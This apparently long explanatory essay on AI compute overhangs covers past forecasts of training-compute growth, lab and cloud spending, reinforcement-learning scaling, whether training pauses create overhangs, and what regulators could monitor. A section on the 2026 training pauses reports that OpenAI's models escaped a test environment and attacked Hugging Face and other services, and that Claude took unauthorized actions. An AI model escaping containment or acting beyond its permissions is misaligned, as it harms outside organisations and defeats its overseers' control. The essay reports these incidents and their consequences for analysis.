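Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on a run, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times AlphaGo Zero's cost, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, so companies would reach their limit in 3.7 to 4.6 years. The US government could spend more. The Manhattan Project took about 1% of GDP at its peak, and NASA took about half that during the Apollo programme. One per cent of GDP in 2018 was $200 billion, and a run would cost that much in five to six years if the trend continued. Carey added three to four years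 in case new kinds of chip made computing 1,000 times cheaper than the usual rate of improvement would. The trend could therefore last between about 3.5 and 10 years.

Correcting the mistake in Carey's formula brings these dates forward by six months at most. If the trend had held, a company would have paid for a $20 billion run by early 2023, and a government for a $200 billion run by mid-2024.

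Nobody came close to Carey's spending limits. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used up about $40 million of hardware value and energy, on chips and servers that cost $800 million to buy. Even the purchase price is only 4% of Carey's limit for a company. The cost of the most expensive known run has since risen roughly tenfold, to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

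Carey had described the limits as upper bounds and acknowledged that the trend might stop sooner, so the forecast was not wrong. But it was based on the assumption that spending would rise until money ran out, and spending growth slowed when large companies could still have paid hundreds of times more.

Carey also calculated that the trend would reach about 13 million petaflop/s-days of compute in 2022 before companies had to stop. Simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 7 million, based on the median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected. Carey thought that, very roughly, this might be enough for adult human intelligence if the AI learned as efficiently as a brain does. By mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. This was less than half of what the trend implied for 2022.

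### Brockman's five years

In mid-2018 Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the trend would probably continue for another five years. He thought existing types of hardware would be enough, without a breakthrough in quantum or optical computing. Carey called this a bold prediction, because companies would have reached their spending limit before the five years were up, and the government could have kept going for only about another year.

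Five more years of elevenfold growth would have multiplied compute by about 160,000. GPT-4, which appeared near the end of that period, used about 125 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, so the prediction was too high by a factor of more than 1,000. Neither Brockman, who argued about hardware, nor Carey, who objected about money, considered whether companies would want to spend that much.

### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

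Brockman had also used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly a person's range of abilities, could plausibly arrive soon. Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit of it had achieved less than they realised, and growth that fast could not last. Progress would therefore probably slow soon, and the systems that existed by then would be less impressive than people expected.

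Garfinkel considered this the default interpretation, because in other fields people worry when research spending rises quickly. Drug companies, for example, have increased their research spending exponentially without developing new drugs any faster.

Garfinkel also wrote that an optimist would need an independent estimate of the compute required to match a human brain, evidence that the trend would reach that amount before it stopped, and a reason to think that compute was nearly all that was missing. He doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for all three.

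*On AI and Compute*, a reply posted in March 2019, questions the first part of Garfinkel's argument. It treats a system's capability as the product of its compute and the quality of its algorithms. If people learn that a system used more compute than they thought, they can conclude either that its algorithms are worse than they thought, as Garfinkel did, or that it is more capable. Garfinkel's conclusion follows only if they already knew how capable the system was. The author conceded, though, that Garfinkel's reading was probably the right default.

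Garfinkel was right that growth in the compute used for the largest training runs would slow, but progress in AI did not slow with it. GPT-3 used at most slightly more compute than AlphaGo Zero, and could do things that no earlier language model could. Language models had used far less compute than the largest Go programs, so their compute could grow quickly for years without setting a new record.

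Judging by sales, he was also wrong that the results would disappoint. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier.

The 2019 reply was more accurate than most of the forecasts. It used a lower estimate of the brain's computing power, which put 18 years of human thought at roughly 10^25 FLOP, and predicted a training run of that size within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 was trained four years later with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The reply also warned that companies might be reluctant to raise research budgets quickly, and that the trend might already have ended. If the trend had continued, a project in late 2019 would have cost about $700 million, and nobody is known to have paid for one that expensive.

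### The slowdown of 2018 to 2021

In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Lyzhov checked OpenAI's trend against newer systems. The compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Lyzhov estimated that returning to the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion. This estimate may be too low, because twelve doublings since AlphaGo Zero, one every 3.4 months, would have required a run more than 2,000 times the size of GPT-3.

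The finding depended partly on AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation on the LessWrong forum had put its training at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly eight times GPT-3's, which would have roughly continued the trend. That calculation assumed DeepMind had trained 600 versions of the program for 14 days each. Lyzhov thought the 14 days covered the whole project, with the versions trained in turn, and used DeepMind's later paper to estimate 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused single TPU chips with boards that hold several, and reduced the figure to 6 × 10^22. With that correction, AlphaStar used well under half the compute OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, and the slowdown looks even clearer.

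### Jones's prediction

Andy Jones published his essay on GPT-3 in July 2020, in the middle of this slowdown. He predicted that Google, Facebook and similar companies would respond within months with projects 100 times larger. The companies could easily afford it, models had kept improving as they grew, and GPT-3 had just demonstrated the benefits of scale.

Nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a training run with anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed that events had fallen far short of his fears, and regretted not making more specific predictions. He had treated his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical, but it had led him to change careers and work on AI safety, and he knew of nobody else who had done the same. He still believed that the companies could afford runs many times larger, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much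 harder than he had thought.

Jones saw a substantial chance of a project ten times larger within 18 months, the longest period he thought "months" could mean. That period, counted from his essay, ended in January 2022. By then the largest published model of GPT-3's kind was Microsoft and Nvidia's, with 530 billion parameters. CSET notes that its developers did not publish how long it trained, but quotes their earlier estimate of 42,000 petaflop/s-days for a model with a trillion parameters. A model about half that size, trained on the same amount of text, would need about 22,000 petaflop/s-days, or six times GPT-3's compute.

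GPT-4 used about 64 times GPT-3's compute and came 32 months after the essay. Google's Gemini Ultra probably passed 100 times GPT-3's compute in December 2023. Jones was therefore right that Google would build such a model, but it took more than three years.

### Why the money stayed unspent

Companies could have paid for much larger training runs from at least 2018, but for about five years they did not. The wealth of the richest firms is therefore a poor guide to when the next large run will happen. The budget explanation for GPT-3 still holds, since it requires only that OpenAI spent more and that the extra spending mattered.

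A chip shortage explains part of the delay. CSET reports that in 2021 high demand pushed graphics card prices to two or three times the retail price. Branwen also thought disrupted supply was one cause of the slowdown, and that it might be temporary. But the largest runs stopped growing in 2018, before the shortage, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Companies also needed a reason to spend the money. One commenter on Lyzhov's post argued that research funds are limited and that a bigger model has to achieve something a company needs. CSET suggests that OpenAI was slow to produce GPT-4 because it had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products that could earn money, such as Codex, which writes code.

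CSET's researchers expected limits on money, chips and parallelism to slow the growth in training compute. They calculated that, if the old trend continued, a single training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years. By the end of 2025, one run would need every chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that future progress would depend much more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute.

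The forecasts were right that the old trend could not continue, but they underestimated how far growth could continue at a slower pace. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Growth picked up after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) credits the launch with starting the boom in AI investment, and reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. ChatGPT had given companies evidence, which they lacked in 2020, that many people would use and pay for a large language model.

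### What the laboratories spend now

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers from cloud companies. The table shows what they spent on computing. The yearly totals for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the other Anthropic figures come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no figure | $0.43 billion |
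| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion planned | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone |

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, gave the $50 billion figure in testimony. Carey thought the most a company could pay for one run was $20 billion. Both companies now spend more than that in a year, although neither was among the giant companies whose research budgets Carey used to set the limit.

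Most of this money does not go into final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments. A final run that cost $400 million would be less than 1% of OpenAI's planned spending for 2026. The largest runs may be bigger than the known ones, however, because there is little public information about the leading companies' models since early 2025.

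Epoch AI compares the laboratories by the number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, that could do the same amount of arithmetic as their chips. These are its estimates for December 2025.

| Laboratory | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
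| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five together had about 6.1 million. The world had roughly 12 to 16 million in operation, depending on how long new chips take to install, so the leading laboratories used between 38% and about half of the total. Epoch AI itself estimates that they probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and AI for images, biology or robotics.

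OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending to triple in 2026 and its capacity to grow about fourfold. By the logarithmic rule, spending would account for 79% of that expected growth in capacity, the same share as in the earlier estimates for training runs.

Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting GPUs rose by about 30% in 2026, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. Better chips still deliver more operations for their purchase price, but a group renting by the hour could afford less computing than a year before. Newly cheap resources can explain little of the progress made in such a market.

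### Capital spending by the cloud companies

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own much of the hardware on which the laboratories run. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their planned spending for the whole year rose between January and October.

| Company | Planned in January 2026 | Planned in October 2026 |
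|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

When Jones wrote in 2020, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on buildings and equipment. Each now spends roughly ten times as much, though not all of it is for AI and only a small part is for training.

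This spending has begun to exceed what the companies earn from their operations. In June, Epoch AI projected that this would happen in the third quarter for these four companies and Oracle combined. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. The four companies' combined shortfall was about $27 billion, which is consistent with Epoch AI's projection, though it excludes Oracle.

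The companies are borrowing to cover the difference. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the large cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027.

Laboratories can also borrow on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for computing centres that Anthropic announced when its sales were less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPUs, which Anthropic leases, and the chip company Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. Epoch AI concludes that financing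 is unlikely to limit the growth of compute soon.

That conclusion rests on one company, and the guarantees came from suppliers that profit when Anthropic uses more chips. Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than this debt, about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, according to Financial Express. This is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. In 2021 Jones concluded that the people who controlled the budgets were much harder to convince than he had expected, but by 2026 many investors were willing to pay for computing years before it would earn anything.

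### When further growth would need a different economy

Like Carey, Epoch AI argues that growth in compute will meet an economic limit, but it expects that limit to be the world's output of chips, not the price of one run. OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the industry as long as they can take over chips from other users. If the two together had 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

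After that, the laboratories' compute could grow only as fast as the industry's total. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even though each new generation of chips provides more compute per dollar. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of US GDP today. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

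More recent figures suggest that the room for such growth could run out sooner. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity the industry adds each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. If the world's total capacity also came to grow 2.5-fold a year while the two laboratories kept quadrupling theirs every year, their share would rise from 20% to 80% in about three years.

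Chip production could also speed up. A commenter on *On AI and Compute* argued in 2019 that if AI companies were willing to pay for huge numbers of processors, manufacturers would build more factories to supply them. That happened to some extent in 2023, when demand surged after ChatGPT. But factories take time to build, and a second surge would start from a much larger base.

Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when the laboratories can no longer increase their spending. If capital spending stayed constant, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and the chips would keep improving. Laboratories could also train new models and look for better methods with the compute they already had.

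## What each explanation implies for future overhangs

OpenAI and Anthropic are quadrupling their computing power every year, which is gradually using up an unused ability to pay for more. A sudden advance could also come from unused cheap resources, such as the graphics cards behind AlexNet. Anyone trying to anticipate the next jump has to look for these two overhangs in different places.

### How the two overhangs differ

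| | Unused cheap resources | Unused ability to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The best operations per dollar on the market, divided by what the field gets now | The most an organisation would pay for one run, divided by the highest cost so far |
| Who could close it | Almost any group with the right idea | A few organisations with money and large clusters |
| Warning | Prices fall for years while a field's compute hardly grows | Fundraising, chip orders and new data centres |
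| Once it is used up | Growth falls to the rate at which hardware gets cheaper | The same, unless the results bring in more money |

If an overhang consists of unused cheap hardware, its size is fairly easy to calculate because chip prices are public. It is harder to know which problem the hardware would help to solve. Moravec's record of AI programs staying at the same speed while prices fell shows that this kind of overhang can build up openly for decades. If the overhang is instead an unused ability to pay, the uncertainty is how much an organisation would be willing to spend.

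Large investments give some warning of a larger budget. Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI ten months before OpenAI published GPT-3. An observer could have predicted a large training run, but not what the model would be able to do. Krizhevsky's purchase of two gaming cards gave no such warning.

Suppose every group in a field spends $1,000 on a training run and uses a type of chip whose compute per dollar has stopped improving. Another type's compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, which is between Epoch AI's two estimates for AI chips. After six years, the first group to switch gets 7.5 times as much compute for its $1,000. Others can follow as soon as they have bought the chips and rewritten their software. After that, the field gains only a factor of 1.4 a year, so a second 7.5-fold gain would take six more years.

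Jones's figures for GPT-3 are an example of the other kind. *Are we in an AI overhang?* put the cost of a petaflop/s-day at about $1,000 on the chips OpenAI used, so the $1 billion that Jones thought a large firm could spend would buy a million petaflop/s-days, or 275 times GPT-3's compute. At $25, Jones's lower limit based on gaming cards, it would buy 11,000 times GPT-3's compute. His estimate of the overhang therefore depends heavily on whether large runs can use the cheapest chips, which he doubted.

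Once a firm had spent its $1 billion, cheaper hardware alone would take about 17 years to provide another 275-fold increase. Jones expected progress to slow to roughly the pace of Moore's law if a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 was not clearly better than people at a wide range of paid work. If it was, he expected investors to keep increasing budgets until the largest models took a substantial share of world output. The gap between what firms could spend and what they do spend can therefore grow again, because a successful model earns money for the next one. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

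A rich firm does not even need to wait for new chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. The deal increased Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's total.

### The cheap second stage of reasoning models

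Reasoning models are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024. Training a reasoning model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, as GPT-3 did. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts difficult problems and gets a reward for correct solutions, which makes similar attempts more likely.

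Laboratories spent very little compute on the RL stage at first. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* collected the few estimates available in 2025:

| Model | Developer | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory | about 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | about 10^23 | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | under 10^20 | under 0.01% |

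DeepSeek-R1 is the most useful comparison for o1, because it had similar test scores and DeepSeek published more about its training. R1's RL stage cost about $1 million. Nvidia and Microsoft first trained their models on worked solutions that other reasoning models had written, so their low figures don't show how much RL a laboratory needs without such a model.

RL compute then grew quickly. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and its chart indicates that o3 used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to the RL stage. If that pace had continued for a year, RL compute would have grown 1,000-fold, compared with about fourfold for total training compute.

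*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) explains why this growth could not last. The table sets pre-training compute to 1. The first two rows are Ord's illustration of o1 and o3, and the third is roughly what xAI's chart showed for Grok 4 in July 2025.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |

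Laboratories could increase RL compute 100-fold while less than doubling total training compute. The next tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by 5.5. If the total grows four- to fivefold a year, that increase would take 13 to 15 months, whereas the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 took four months.

Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by October 2025. By the table's figures, growth since o1 was nearer to 100-fold, so most of the increase he estimated probably came before OpenAI finished training o1. Either way, the increase at most doubled laboratories' training costs.

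By 2026, at least one developer had gone past the third row. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than the base model's pre-training took. Cursor increased RL compute 20-fold without changing the base.

### New money or money from elsewhere

OpenAI could have paid for its first reasoning models with a tiny part of its existing budget. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and assumes that RL for its reasoning models took 1% to 30% as much compute as their base models. If the base model was GPT-4o, 30% of Epoch AI's highest estimate of its compute is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At Epoch AI's price per operation for DeepSeek's pre-training, this would cost about $30 million, or 0.6% of the $5 billion.

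Less than half of the $5 billion went into final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with the two Chinese companies whose stock market listings had revealed their spending.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
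| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. A company with these proportions could double the cost of a final run by moving about a tenth to a quarter of its research compute to it, without raising money. The shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training compute. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

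The first hundredfold increase in RL compute therefore needed little or no new money and did not depend on newly cheap chips, since laboratories already had the compute and had been using it for other things. They had lacked a method that made RL worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute.

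This overhang resembled a stock of cheap resources in most practical ways. DeepSeek could catch up with o1 for about $1 million because it already had a suitable base model, and no large purchase gave advance warning. But the stock ran out within about a year, and growth in RL compute then slowed to that of total training compute. Because budgets are still rising, total training compute grows much faster than hardware gets cheaper.

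SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that all of the company's gains over 18 months came from RL and other training done after the base model. Ord attributes more to the longer answers that RL makes possible. In the case he examined, writing about 30 times as much text improved a reasoning model more than RL did at a fixed length. Users pay for the extra computing every time they use the model, so much of the gain did not come from cheap training.

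Ord also judged that RL scales poorly. On a mathematics competition test, OpenAI's charts show that 100 times as much computing per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that RL would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in computing per answer, and that the cheap gains were nearly over.

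Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate depends on a few points read from charts with no numbers on one axis. Better methods can also change the result. In one much smaller-scale comparison, a newer RL method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about one and a half to two years. Ord's arithmetic on total compute still holds, but it cannot predict how fast the models will improve.

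### The argument that a pause builds an overhang

Some people who worry about advanced AI oppose a pause in training because they expect it to create an overhang. While laboratories were not allowed to train larger models, chips would improve and companies would become richer. When the pause ended, laboratories would use the better chips and extra money, and capabilities would quickly reach the level they would have reached without a pause. Safety researchers would have little time to study the models in between, and society would have to adapt to several years of progress at once.

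The argument that a pause would be followed by a fast rebound depends on different premises under the two explanations. If cheap resources drive advances, chips must keep getting cheaper during the pause. If budgets do, companies must be able to pay for much larger training runs afterward, so their revenue or their investors' confidence has to survive the pause. A fast rebound also requires that someone keep buying chips during the pause, because factories cannot supply several years' worth of hardware in a few months.

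Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow 125-fold over three years. The table shows how much larger a training run could be after a three-year pause, using Epoch AI's estimates that price-performance improves 1.35- to 1.49-fold a year.

| What continues during the pause | Possible increase in the largest run |
|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper, but budgets stay the same | 2.5- to 3.3-fold |
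| Chips get cheaper and budgets double every year | 20- to 26-fold |
| Both continue at recent rates | about 125-fold |

Cheaper chips alone would restore only about a fifth to a quarter of the lost growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the feared jump depends on whether companies would keep earning and raising money.

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) calculated a much larger jump. Nvidia's gaming cards had become four times better at running models from one generation to the next, so three generations in three years would give a 64-fold gain. If better methods gave an equal gain, the total would be 4,096-fold, and doubling budgets every year would raise it to about 32,000-fold.

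This calculation is too pessimistic about hardware, because Nvidia has released gaming cards about every two years, not every year. With Epoch AI's price trend and Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every 16 months, it gives a 90- to 130-fold gain. That would still be a large jump, but a factor of eight comes from the assumption about budgets.

### The critics of the argument

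*Against “argument from overhang risk”* questions whether the inputs would keep growing during a pause. It predicts that a pause would reduce demand for chips, research, supporting software and new staff all at once. Laboratories would then have to rebuild these inputs, and some of that work could only happen in sequence. It cites the chip shortage of the time as evidence that hardware would still limit progress after a pause.

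The author also argues that a pause leaves researchers worse off only if laboratories then use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. People who want more time with powerful models often expect the last stage before superhuman AI to take only a few years. If laboratories needed just as long to use up the overhang, researchers would lose none of this time.

Several commenters replied that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs, so companies would still buy chips to serve users and researchers would still improve methods on smaller models. One thought such a pause would create about 90% of the feared overhang. Another pointed out that existing commitments would delay any cut in hardware research by several years. The author answered that Nvidia's plans could hardly be independent of its largest customers.

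The author's point about demand and the commenters' point about existing models have both become stronger since 2024. Five laboratories now use up to about half of the world's AI compute, so a pause that made them buy less would affect chip makers far more than it would have then. Selling existing models also brings in far more money than it did, and a cap on large training runs would leave that business in place, at least until competition between similar models drove prices down.

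*Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) objects to the term. When its author asked friends what "compute overhang" meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thinks this definition is useless because the amount of hardware needed depends on the methods available. For forecasting, what matters is how much hardware a laboratory uses and could use, not how many chips the world contains.

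A participant in the discussion distinguished overhangs that exist before human-level AI from those that exist after it. Before human-level AI, a new method might reach that level with less compute than the largest attainable training run would use. Afterward, the AI might improve its own methods and get much more out of the same machines. A pause on large training runs affects the two differently, since better methods could appear without any larger run. People who disagree about whether a pause builds an overhang may therefore be talking about different kinds of overhang.

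AI Impacts describes two simple models of a laboratory resuming training after a pause. It either catches up to where it would have been without the pause or continues at the old rate from where it stopped. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two, partly because laboratories learn from each run. A team would do better on a run of 10^28 FLOP if it had done one of 10^27 the year before. Revenue, AI tools that help researchers, and access to talent also depend on continued progress.

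### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs, from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, for cases of catch-up growth. In such a case, an outside event interrupts steady progress, and better inputs then quickly return it to the old trend.

The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The war had diverted industry from racing cars while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. Records rose very quickly for two years after the 1963 record, but never quite reached the pre-war trend.

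Jet engines kept improving because armed forces and airlines paid for them. Racing cars made up almost none of the market, so a pause in racing did not affect the supply. Video game players had likewise paid for improvements in the graphics cards used to train AlexNet. A stock of cheap resources can therefore build up during a pause if other customers pay for the improvements. This is less likely for today's AI chips, whose main customers would be the ones pausing.

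Other technologies offer even less support. Optical fibre cables stalled and then caught up for a technical reason, since the next design needed three changes at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, and this doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper to make. Advocates of nuclear power think lighter regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, but they don't expect the millionfold fall implied by extending the 1960s trend to the present.

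Participants in the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* also considered the US navy between the world wars, where something similar may have happened. But warship tonnage probably depended more on international politics than on technology, and no other great power's navy followed the same pattern.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons for the lack of examples. Temporary bans often last, and when governments lift them, they usually keep some restrictions. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines in 1975, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. A ban also discourages investors and students. Investors may return quickly when the ban ends, but it takes longer to bring back staff who have found other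 work.

This evidence makes a full rebound less likely, but it is weak. Fast-growing technologies are rarely interrupted from outside, so there were few cases in which an overhang could have appeared. In none of them could companies keep earning from existing products while they waited.

### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after their models broke into other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each workload before allowing it to resume, and later reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

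According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that its largest planned RL runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It had also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first such commitment by a leading laboratory.

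Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause covered the riskier reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the pause followed three incidents the company had disclosed on 30 July and another that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Most RL had resumed by early September, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

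The pauses were too short to build much of an overhang. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 6% in two weeks and about 20% in six. Neither company stopped selling its existing models, and OpenAI kept some of its research running. All three premises of the overhang argument therefore held, and the companies lost time but could still expand.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company said the model came from its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI was already testing Astra's abilities by early August, so much of the training must have taken place before or during the pause. The release is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a laboratory recovers, even though it looks like a rebound.

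Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that during the pause Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave pre-training researchers work on safeguards. The simple catch-up model does not account for the effort a paused laboratory puts into work that would not make its next model more capable.

Both pauses were voluntary and separate, so they would also have given competitors a chance to catch up. In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause alone. After the incidents, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Coordination would deal with that problem, but it would make any stored-up compute matter more, because several companies could resume at once.

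Proponents of slowing down answer the overhang argument mainly by pointing out that AI companies' demand has sped up chip production and led to projects to build and restart nuclear power stations near data centres. They argue that continued progress adds to the compute available for the next jump, and that a pause would slow this growth. The argument is convincing for a pause that reduces revenue and investment, but a few weeks without some training runs did not reduce either.

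### What regulators could monitor

If advances come from larger budgets, regulators can concentrate on a few organisations and on things that are hard to hide, such as chip orders, electricity use and large data centres. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, along with another estimate, to judge that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Given Epoch AI's ranges for the length of the run and the rental price of the chips, the run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Outside observers can therefore tell that a large run is possible, but regulators would need company records to measure it.

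Those records would have to cover more than final runs. By Denain and Wu's figures, companies spend 4 to 10 times as much on all research and development compute as on their final runs, and could quickly move some of that compute to a final run. During a pause, regulators would also need to know how many chips a company was using to serve customers, since it could switch many of them to training when the pause ended.

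A fixed limit on training compute becomes less useful as hardware gets cheaper. AI Impacts notes that it is much easier to monitor runs above 10^26 FLOP than all runs above 10^20. At the price Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's pre-training, 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million. If operations per dollar grow 1.35- to 1.49-fold a year, that cost will fall to $1 million in 13 to 18 years, and a limit of 10^26 FLOP will then have to be enforced on many ordinary groups. If methods also keep improving at Hernandez and Brown's rate, a group could match what a 10^26 FLOP run achieves today for $1 million in about six years, using far less compute than the limit.

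AI Impacts recommends that governments plan what will follow a limit before they impose it, and suggests a limit that rises gradually. If the limit rose as fast as hardware became cheaper, falling hardware prices would not create an overhang. Companies' ability to pay could still grow much faster than the limit, so regulators would have to raise it in steps rather than remove it all at once.

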